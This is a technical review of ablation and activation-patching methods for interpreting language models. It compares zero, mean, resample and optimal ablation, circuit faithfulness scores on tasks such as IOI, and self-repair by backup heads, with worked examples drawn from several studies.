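Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2.5, so zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 5 on the true statement, which makes the signal for "true" five times as strong when the researcher meant to remove it. On the false statement the contrast changes sign, so the dose is −5, which also pushes hard towards "true". Replacing the activation with a mean of 2.6 would be close to neutral for this pair, with a dose of −0.2 on the true statement. But if another pair has activations of 2.45 and 2.55, the same mean gives a dose of −2, twice the dose from swapping in the partner's activation. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that in standard ablations the data determine the dose, which differs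 for every pair.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson try to get rid of this arbitrariness by starting from a definite question: how well could the model have done on a task without this component? They measure the damage from an ablation by its gap,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\text{ablated}}(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The comparison is with the intact model's own predictions, so an ablation that corrected one of the model's mistakes would count as damage too.

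Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing an activation. Deletion removes information about the input $x$ that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model process $x$ as if it were a different input. The false information can also conflict with information from other components, so that the model processes $x$ in a way it never processed any training input.

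They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives probabilities of (1, 0) on $x$ and (0, 1) on $x'$. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would answer (0.5, 0.5), and its loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, would measure how much the missing information mattered. If a researcher instead copies in the component's value from $x'$, the classifier assigns probability 0 to the right answer, and the resulting infinite loss does not measure this.

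Li and Janson call an ablation total if its replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. Counterfactual prompts don't, because $\pi(x)$ still resembles $x$, and neither does adding noise to the original activation, because some of the signal remains. Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about $x$, so Li and Janson argue that if one does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing.

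Li and Janson distinguish spoofing from leaving the natural distribution. They observe that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's value, so nearly any change to a single component is unnatural. They don't classify such changes as spoofing when they are harmless, but a natural state is spoofed if it belongs to the wrong input.

### The optimal constant

Optimal ablation uses the constant with the smallest gap:

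$$a^* = \arg\min_{v}\; g(v), \qquad g(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid do(a = v)),\, M(x)\big)$$

The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap is short. Let $A$ be the replacement value, which may be random. Because $A$ is independent of $x$, the average loss over the cases where $A = v$ is just $g(v)$. The overall gap is therefore an average of values of $g$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

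$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A\,[g(A)] \;\ge\; \min_v g(v) = g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The argument fails without independence. A counterfactual prompt can do less damage than the best constant, and it does none in the extreme case where $\pi(x) = x$.

There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. For an attention head, they optimise the vector before the output projection, so that the projected constant can only point in directions the head could produce.

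In the example with $|a - 5|$, the best constants are 4 and 6. Both leave the result at 1, so the gap is zero, as with resampling. With $|a - b|$, the best constant under squared error is 5, and the result is 1 instead of 0. No single number can match $b$ on every input, so some spoofing remains. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally carries strong, exact information, there may be no value that conveys uncertainty about it.

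Pochinkov and colleagues tested a related method that needs no training: replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value. They too divide the damage into lost information and added noise. They ablated random halves of the attention neurons in four models and measured how often the top prediction was right. Accuracy in the language model Mistral 7B fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. In an image model the three constants were about equally good. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, the most common value was the best of the three at 50% ablation and the worst at 90%. Replacement activations from random text did much more damage in most cases, but the text was random characters and tokens, a harsher source than other prompts from the same task. No fixed recipe was best everywhere, which is some reason to search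 for the constant separately in each network.

### What optimal ablation finds on IOI

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn on IOI prompts. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation and 17.7% of the gap under resample ablation. If spoofing explains all of the excess gap under the three older methods, most of the damage measured with those methods came from the replacement value and not from the missing information.

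| Method | Average gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual prompts | 0.0296 | 1 |

The rank correlations compare how each method orders the 156 components by importance. Li and Janson regard counterfactual prompts as the best earlier measure where a good $\pi$ exists, so they take the correlation of 0.907 as a point in favour of their method, which needs no $\pi$. But methods can rank components similarly and still give gaps of different sizes. The optimal gap was 88.9% of the counterfactual gap for the median component, whereas the average optimal gap was only about an eighth of the average counterfactual gap. The two methods must therefore give very different gaps for some of the most important components.

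Li and Janson also tested circuits by keeping some connections between components and ablating the rest. They trained a search algorithm to find the best circuit of each size under each kind of ablation. For circuits with 1,000 connections on IOI, the best circuit's gap was 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

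The hand-found circuits look much worse under the other methods than under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, the search found IOI circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found one and gaps 84–85% lower. On Greater-Than, the reduction was 70–84%. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better on IOI and 42% better on Greater-Than.

Li and Janson argue that a score is more believable if it rates the hand-found circuits highly, because those circuits come from thorough study of the mechanism and probably do contain the important parts. This is reasonable but somewhat circular, since the score is partly meant to determine whether those circuits are right. The high ratings might also come from the constants themselves. In GPT-2 small, the constants for all the heads and MLPs come to about 18,000 adjustable numbers. Trained together on a single task,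 they might make up for parts that a circuit lacks, which would shrink the differences between good and mediocre circuits. Training constants for random circuits of the same size would be a good check, because their gaps should stay high if the constants aren't making up for missing parts.

### What the smallest loss can't tell us

The definition doesn't require $a^*$ to be close to the component's natural outputs, so gradient descent will settle on a vector that the component never produces if that vector lowers the loss. A constant carries no information about which prompt was given, but it can still carry information about the whole task, such as that the next word should be a name. The mean can carry this kind of information too, but unlike $a^*$, it isn't trained to lower the loss.

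The low loss may even come from a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson concede that their method could elicit one, especially when several paths lead to the same answer. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument is less convincing for IOI, where Wang and colleagues reported backup heads that contribute more after the Name Mover Heads are ablated.

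A more basic objection is that the best achievable performance without a component isn't what would have happened if the component had behaved differently. Suppose $a$ is either −1 or 1, $b$ always equals $a$, and the output is the sign of $2a + b$. Setting $a$ to 0 leaves the sign of $b$, which is always correct, so the optimal gap is zero. But flipping $a$ alone flips the output, because $a$ has more weight than $b$. Optimal ablation shows that the network doesn't need $a$, but not that $a$ would decide the output if the two disagreed. Resampling $a$ does show this, but only by making $a$ and $b$ disagree, which never happens naturally.

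For the same reason, spoofing is sometimes useful to a researcher. If copying in a Duplicate Token Head's signal from another sentence makes the model choose the wrong name, Li and Janson would count the error as a distortion, because it exaggerates how much losing the head harms performance. But a researcher testing whether the model follows the head's signal can use the same error as evidence that it does.

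Optimal ablation is therefore most useful as a lower bound on the damage from replacing a component's activation with a constant. If the best constant still does serious damage, a badly chosen value can't fully explain the damage from zero or mean ablation. If the best constant does almost no damage, the model can do this task nearly as well without the component's information, but it may still use that information when it is available.

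### Narrowing the claim to fit the method

Sometimes the alternatives to zeroing are impractical. Park and colleagues studied attention heads that become active when developers train a model to reason at length. Their competition maths and graduate-level science questions vary so much in length and content that it's hard to build a reference set for a mean, let alone matched counterfactual prompts. The researchers zeroed five to ten heads at a time and measured the effect on benchmark scores.

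Zeroing the reasoning heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score from 26.6% to 16.6% on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and from 66.2% to 59.0% on AMC, an easier one. Park and colleagues interpret such drops only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal", not as an accurate measure of what the heads contribute in normal operation. This narrow interpretation is appropriate because zeroing removed the heads' average output along with their information.

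Park and colleagues had a weaker reason for passing over mean ablation. In a pilot on AMC, replacing five reasoning heads with their means lowered the score from about 60% to about 50%, and so did replacing five heads from the original model's circuit. They concluded that the method was poor at telling the groups apart, but the two groups may have mattered about equally, in which case similar drops would be the correct result. Zero ablation did separate the groups on AMC, though not in the direction one might expect, since the score fell further without the original model's heads (to 53.0%) than without the reasoning heads. In the version with 7 billion parameters, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%, so even the narrower claim that these heads are necessary fails on that test.

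## Checking whether other methods give the same answer

Park and colleagues ablated the same two groups of heads with zeros and with means, and found a difference between the groups only with zeros. Such disagreements are common, and since 2023 several teams have studied them directly by repeating an experiment with one part of the method changed. The change often altered which components seemed to matter, and sometimes whether a circuit seemed to work.

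### Noise and substitute names

In an influential early use of patching, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. They added random noise to the token vectors of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower"), so that the model no longer predicted "Paris". They then restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time. Restoring them had the largest effect in the early-middle layers at the subject's last token, which suggested that the model retrieves the fact there.

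Zhang and Nanda repeated this experiment with 145 pairs of prompts and two ways of corrupting the subject. The original method added noise three times as variable as the token vectors. The other replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". When they restored a window of five layers at a time, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 and substitution produced hardly any. Over a range of window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with substitution.

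Restoring a window of several layers together made the location look sharper. With noise, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that noise exaggerates the peak. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, substitution gave the sharper peak. Li and Janson later reran the factual-recall localisation with an optimised constant in place of the noise, and the peak was 42.6%, against 20.2% with noise. Their method was designed to distort as little as possible, so a sharp peak isn't in itself a sign of distortion.

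Zhang and Nanda also compared the two corruptions on IOI. They corrupted the second "John" in 500 sentences, restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using the probability of the right name as the score, they detected these heads from the main groups in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

| Group | Heads | Detected with a substitute name | Detected with noise |
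|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate Token | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Negative Name Movers make the correct answer less likely. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Each method found six of these 13 heads, but not the same six, so a researcher who relied on only one method would have missed seven.

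Some of the disagreement came from using probability as the score. After a name substitution, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One Negative Name Mover lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected because the threshold for a harmful head was a fall of 0.027. Noise left the probability at 0.13, so harmful heads could lower it further. With the logit difference as the score, both corruptions revealed both Negative Name Movers, and the number of heads detected differed only for the Duplicate Token Heads.

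The choice of which name to corrupt also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching missed most of the Name Movers, but when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every technique found all three. Neither experiment seems to have failed, because patching traces whatever information differs between the two prompts, and these experiments changed different information.

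But noise also seems to disrupt some of the mechanisms being studied. With the probability score, noise made one further head, 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0, counting from zero), look harmful to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that the head usually attends from the second "John" to the first, but mostly stopped doing so under noise.

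Noise also changed the Name Movers' behavior. On clean sentences, they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58, and after a name substitution they behave the same way with the roles exchanged. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". One would expect a head that lacks information about which name is repeated to split its attention evenly. But the two weights add up to only 0.47, less than "Mary" normally gets alone, so the heads were also attending less to names overall.

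In the most telling test, Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, which largely determine where the Name Movers attend. After a name substitution, this restored the logit difference to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. After noise, it reached only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention didn't return to normal. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also sends corrupted information to the Name Movers by other routes. They call their evidence tentative, and recommend substitution wherever a suitable substitute exists.

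### The IOI circuit's 87%

In Wang and colleagues' test, the IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. That number strongly influences how much people trust the circuit, but Miller and colleagues showed that it changes easily with the details of the test. They varied one part of the test at a time, keeping the model, the circuit and the type of sentence the same. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, where the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, and others gave scores below 0%, where it favours "John".

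The most important change was that Miller and colleagues ablated each connection outside the circuit separately, so a receiving head got the original signal from some heads and a replacement from others. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by keeping the chosen heads and ablating the others. Each remaining head could therefore send its output to every other remaining head, including along connections that the circuit leaves out.

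This version matches the published circuit most closely, and its median score was well over 100%, meaning its preference was stronger than the full model's. A circuit containing everything relevant would match the model's preference, so the missing connections must include some that normally reduce that preference.

The same issue can make a poor circuit look excellent. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia language models copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. The 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 12% of the time when they kept only a small set of connections, and 97% of the time when they kept every outgoing connection from the same components. Someone who tested only components would have called the set nearly complete.

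Other changes moved the IOI score in less dramatic ways:

- Replacing activations with values from individual sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with means.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.
- The score rose steadily with the number of sentences in the mean. An average over a few sentences probably still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.
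- Sentences in the order "John and Mary ... John" and those in the order "Mary and John ... John" gave systematically different scores.

The score even depends on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues average first, so the circuit scores $2.5/2.5 = 100\%$. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Dividing first also gave much higher scores on the real data.

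Neither average shows how the circuit behaves on a single sentence. In Miller and colleagues' tests, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Outliers that large can arise when the full model barely prefers either name, because calculating the score then involves dividing by a number close to zero. The wide middle range is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that the 87% average comes partly from the circuit overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others.

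Miller and colleagues surveyed seven influential papers and found that no two used the same method throughout. So published faithfulness scores for different circuits are not comparable, and a circuit that scores 90% under one method may well be worse than one that scores 70% under another.

### Two correct circuits for one model

In a trained network, nobody knows the right circuit, so it's hard to tell whether two methods disagree because one is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used models with a known mechanism. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, without training. One such model, X-Proportion, reads a string and outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For "xaxx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

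The model has two layers with one attention head each. The first layer's head and the second layer's MLP do nothing, which leaves four parts: the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output. The question is whether the direct connection from the input to the second head belongs to the circuit.

This connection carries both the character and its position, but the head uses only the position, which it needs to tell which characters came earlier. Resample ablation replaces the connection's activation with one from the same position in another string. The third character of that string may be different, but it is still in third position, so the head gets the information it needs, the output stays correct, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position too, so the head can no longer tell which characters came earlier, and the connection seems essential.

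Both results are right about this model. The program needs the positions, but they never differ between strings of the same length. In Miller and colleagues' words, "The ablation partly determines the task." Rebuilding the program from nothing requires the connection, but explaining why "xaxx" and "aaxa" give different outputs does not.

In this model, mean ablation could give either answer, depending on whether the researcher takes a separate mean for each position. So "we used mean ablation" isn't a full description of an experiment.

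Overlooking this can make a good method look bad. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic circuit-finding algorithms on this model and one other compiled model. They defined the correct circuits as the connections needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched using resampling or approximations to it. None of the algorithms fully recovered those circuits. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits as the connections needed under resampling, and adjusted two of the algorithms to judge individual connections instead of whole components. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

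### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments suggest that the replacement value matters much more for some tests than for others. *Through the Looking Glass* examines individual predictions of a model with the same design as GPT-2 small and selects the components that contribute most to each predicted token. It reports two tests of these components, each with three replacement values.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
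|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the selected components: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Replace everything else: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The methods nearly agree about whether the prediction needs these components but disagree badly about whether the components are enough. One likely reason is that the second test replaces far more components. The model has 46,080 components by this paper's count, and a typical prediction draws 90% of its net support from about 53 of them. Testing whether the prediction needs those few dozen means replacing them, which removes their support whatever goes in their place, while testing whether they are enough means replacing the tens of thousands of others, so the prediction then depends on what replaces them.

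*Through the Looking Glass* argues that zero makes the circuit look better than any other choice does, for a reason unrelated to the circuit. On this model, the contributions against the predicted token add up to about twenty times the net support for it, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes them. This can't fully explain the result, because zeroing also removes the outside contributions for the token, which should cancel most of those against it. But rival tokens lose support too, so the right token may still rank first with little support of its own. In a related test, the model gave the right token 12% of the time with every component at that position zeroed.

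The paper also searches for the smallest set of components that is enough to produce a prediction. One version of the search zeroes all other components, and another replaces their activations with those a linear map predicts from the previous layer, which should keep the model in more familiar states. The median set sizes were 16 and 18 components, respectively. This is good evidence that small sets suffice with either method, but weaker evidence about which components are responsible for the prediction. Even with the same replacement method, two searches from different starting points usually found sets that only partly overlapped.

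Bayat Makou and colleagues decided whether copying circuits were specialised for rare or common words by changing the ablation. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training text, added a mixed condition, and searched for copying circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which might mean that the models copy rare words differently.

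To find out, they added the connections that appeared in only one condition to the core that all five conditions share. If these connections specialise in rare words, for example, they should raise accuracy on rare words more than on the other conditions. The table gives that extra benefit in percentage points, calculated from the reported averages.

| Model size | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
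| 70 million | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 160 million | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 410 million | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 billion | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The benefit was small but statistically significant in every model under resampling ablation. It nearly vanished under zero ablation and wasn't significant in any model under mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the resampling, not from real specialisation.

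The table doesn't support that conclusion well. In the three largest models, zero ablation reduced accuracy to below 0.4%, as they acknowledge, so almost no benefit could have appeared. Under mean ablation, the benefit in those models was two to four times as large as under resampling, but it didn't reach significance because the results varied more across the fifteen combinations of condition and search. When they added a fifth band of very rare words, the average benefit under mean ablation was positive in all three searches for every model, and it was significant in two models in an exploratory test.

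Their broader point is better supported. Under resampling, the added connections helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own, so any specialisation is slight.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, changing the replacement value made little difference. The paper tests circuits for six tasks in five language models by zeroing each task's circuit and measuring accuracy on every task. Using mean activations instead of zeros gave very similar drops in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs. The main finding, that removing a task's own circuit hurts that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit does, also held. With the paper's main search method, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 with means.

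Changing the search method made a much bigger difference. The paper uses two fast approximations to patching, which estimate every component's effect from gradients without patching each one. The circuits these two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits the main method found for two different tasks shared 56%. So the choice of search method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, and varying only the replacement value would not have shown this.

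In a smaller experiment from May 2026, two ablation methods changed the same feature in opposite directions. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one attention head in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, which seemed to show that the head drove the feature, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. For another feature and another head, both methods produced a drop of about 30%.

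The head never outputs zero in ordinary use, which is a reason to trust the mean result more than the zero result. But this mean came from test sequences that all contained a repetition, so it may preserve part of the head's signal. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their IOI averages. A mean over sequences without repetition would be a fairer test, and until someone runs it, we can't tell from either result what the head does.

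### Different questions or wrong answers

On one view, these methods don't really disagree, because each gives the correct answer to a different question. Miller and colleagues say that a researcher should use zeros if the IOI circuit is meant to include whatever decides that a name should come next, and means if that is taken for granted and the question is how the model picks the right name. But the choice also depends on what goes into the mean. An average over ordinary web text would also remove the expectation of a name, so it would probably act much like zero.

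This view fully explains X-Proportion. It also explains why corrupting different names reveals different heads, and why tests of components and tests of connections give different scores for IOI. But the two IOI tests aren't equally good. Wang and colleagues made a claim about connections, so a test of connections is the right one. The 87% from the component test is correct, but that test is easier to pass.

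Another example is a circuit for sports facts in Pythia 2.8B, which Miller and colleagues also examined. The model has to name an athlete's sport from three options. With mean ablation, the model was right 33% of the time, which is chance. With resampling, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in another sport and pushed the model towards that sport. If the source athlete were chosen at random, the sport would match about a third of the time, and resampling would probably also give about 33%. The gap therefore depends largely on how the researchers picked the source prompts.

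On the other view, there is a single question that most researchers have in mind, and some methods answer it badly. Write $f(x, y)$ for the model's output when the circuit processes the prompt $x$ and everything outside the circuit has the activations $y$. A reasonable question is what the output would be on average with typical values of $y$ from a reference set. Resampling many times and averaging the outputs estimates this directly. Mean ablation averages the activations first:

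$$\mathbb{E}_y\,[f(x, y)] \quad \text{(resampling)} \qquad\qquad f(x, \mathbb{E}[y]) \quad \text{(mean ablation)}$$

If $f$ is linear in $y$, resampling and mean ablation give the same result. Otherwise their results can differ by any amount, as in the earlier example of $|a - 5|$, where resampling gives 1 and mean ablation gives 0. For this question, mean ablation takes less compute but only approximates resampling, and the gap between the two results is the error in that approximation.

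However, a researcher who wants to know what happens when information is missing has reason to avoid resampling, because of what Li and Janson call spoofing. So the argument shows that mean ablation can give a wrong answer to the question about typical values, but not that every researcher should ask that question.

The case that a method is giving a wrong answer, rather than answering a different question, is strongest with noise. Whichever corruption they used, Zhang and Nanda wanted to know which heads help GPT-2 small complete ordinary IOI sentences. When noise makes a helpful head look harmful and the head's usual attention pattern disappears, it is more plausible that the noise broke the head than that the result answers a different question. Averaging over too few sentences is also a mistake, because it gives a poor estimate of the mean the researcher intended to use.

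*Through the Looking Glass* falls somewhere in between. The 33% under zeroing is a valid measure of whether the selected components can produce the token in an otherwise empty position, but it would be a misleading measure of whether they are enough against the background the model normally provides. The 3% under resampling isn't a clean measure of that either, because the new background comes from another input and may support another token.

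Some disagreements fit neither view. A probability that is already near zero can't fall much further, and a model with an accuracy of 0.4% can't show a difference of two percentage points. In the Pythia experiment, one method found a statistically significant benefit and the other didn't, even though the second measured a larger benefit in three of the five models. Before interpreting a disagreement, researchers should check that both methods left the model working well enough to show an effect, and should compare effect sizes as well as p-values.

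Once these explanations are ruled out, the pattern of disagreement can be informative. If zeroing a component does a lot of damage but replacing its output with the mean or a resampled value does little, the later layers probably rely on its average output more than on how that output varies. If resampling does much more damage than the mean, false information from the component can cause errors that missing information does not. If the mean does more damage than resampling, the damage may come from giving the later layers a value that the component never produces. These are hypotheses to test, since conflicts with the rest of the network's state can produce the same patterns.

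### What agreement shows

When ablating a component has an effect under several methods, as it does for the selected components in *Through the Looking Glass*, the effect probably doesn't come from a quirk of one replacement value. Finding no effect with several methods is also stronger evidence that a component doesn't matter than a single null result, which covers only one replacement value.

If a component's average output is close to zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same experiment, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most activations inside attention heads are roughly symmetric about zero, so this may happen often with individual heads.

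Methods may also agree because all of them break the model. Some of the circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* consist almost entirely of whole MLP blocks (over 90% in the two Gemma models, with the main search method). Replacing that much of a network with either zeros or means could ruin its performance on any task. The paper compares removing each circuit with removing random sets of the same size and composition. Removing the circuit usually does more damage, so the choice of components matters. But when both zeros and means do severe damage, a high correlation between their effects doesn't show that either one measures what the circuit normally does.

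Using different replacement values also doesn't test the assumptions that all the methods share. The prompts, the score and the list of candidate components usually stay the same. Every method lets later layers respond to the change, so each can underestimate a component's importance if later layers compensate for its loss.

Agreement between methods can't show that the network normally uses a component if every method disturbs the network in the same way. In the earlier example of $|a - b|$, zero, mean and resample ablation of $a$ all change the result, even though it never varies on ordinary inputs. A researcher who ran all three might conclude that variation in $a$ normally drives the output, and trying more replacement values for $a$ alone would not reveal the mistake.

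## Allowing for later layers that compensate

When later layers make up for part of an ablation's effect, researchers call it self-repair.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in the IOI circuit, where three Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the output. When they ablated all three, other heads that normally do little of this copying took over, which kept the ablation from ruining the answer. They named eight of these other heads Backup Name Mover Heads.

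*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much the backup heads compensate when the Name Movers are ablated. On its prompts, ablating the Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together had 1.9 times the effect of ablating each separately and adding the results.

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit when everything else stays the same. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes any changes in later layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two on 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. They had expected it to lower the logit by at least that much, because later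 layers might need the ablated layer's output.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the model's top prediction, also pushed it down less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of what was lost. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout during training taught GPT-2 small to keep backups. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

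Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was very uneven. For the same head, the network might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another. So a researcher can't correct ablation scores by assuming that a fixed share of each effect is hidden.

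### Where the restored part comes from

Some self-repair involves no backup at all. Before a transformer converts its final vector into logits, layer normalisation divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a helpful head usually shortens the vector, which scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component changes,

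$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. A researcher can remove this source of self-repair by reusing the divisors from the intact run.

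Rescaling explains little of the response in some other experiments. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* kept the original divisors, the IOI backups still grew in importance by about 80% as much. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

Another source of self-repair is erasure. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often do much of the erasing, and that different neurons do it on different prompts. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI circuit to the two Negative Name Movers. Some other heads, which had no large negative effect before the ablation, began to promote the correct name after it.

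### An output that would have happened anyway

Compensation can completely hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose component A adds 2 to the score for "Mary", and a later component B adds whatever is missing from 2, so that $B = 2 - A$. The output, $A + B$, is then 2 whether or not A is ablated.

| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
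| Remove A and keep B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact run A produced the whole output, but removing A has no effect because B then produces the same output.

Philosophers call this preemption. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, but her throw was still the cause. If both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough, it is a case of overdetermination. A network would have this structure if A and B both added 2 and the next step capped the total at 2.

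Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and says that simple ablation would find the preempting component but miss the backup. This doesn't fit his own example, in which the bottle breaks even without Suzy's throw. If compensation is complete, ablating one component at a time misses both. In real networks compensation is usually incomplete, so ablating the main component still has an effect, though a smaller one. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, where similar components usually each add something measurable.

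Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to their example in which either of two inputs is enough, a case suited to restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. This method would find A but not B, because B's activation in the clean run is 0, so copying it into another run restores nothing.

A researcher has to remove the main component before looking for a dormant backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablates the Name Movers, then ranks other heads by how much their own ablation effect grows. This method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. The test somewhat favours this method, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight documented backups by their behaviour after the same ablation.

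### Holding the backup fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation deals with preemption by holding part of the situation fixed. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, an activation $a$ caused an output if there is a replacement value $a'$ and a set of other activations $W$ such that

$$M\big(x \mid do(a = a',\; W = W(x))\big) \neq M(x)$$

where $W(x)$ are the values that $W$ had in the unaltered run. (If the candidate cause consists of several activations, it must also contain none that it could do without.) In the bottle case, Billy's rock didn't in fact hit the bottle. If we keep that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. In the numerical example, $W$ is B, and the last row of the table is the test.

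Overdetermination needs a different experiment. If A and B each add 2 and either alone reaches the cap, ablating A while holding B at its actual value of 2 doesn't change the output. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, A and B together are the cause and each is part of it, so the researcher has to ablate both.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* ran the fixed-backup test on IOI. After ablating the Name Movers, it reset the eight documented backups to their outputs from the intact run, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This shows that the backups' response had been supporting the answer. A logit difference of about 1.7 remained, so other components must also have been supporting it.

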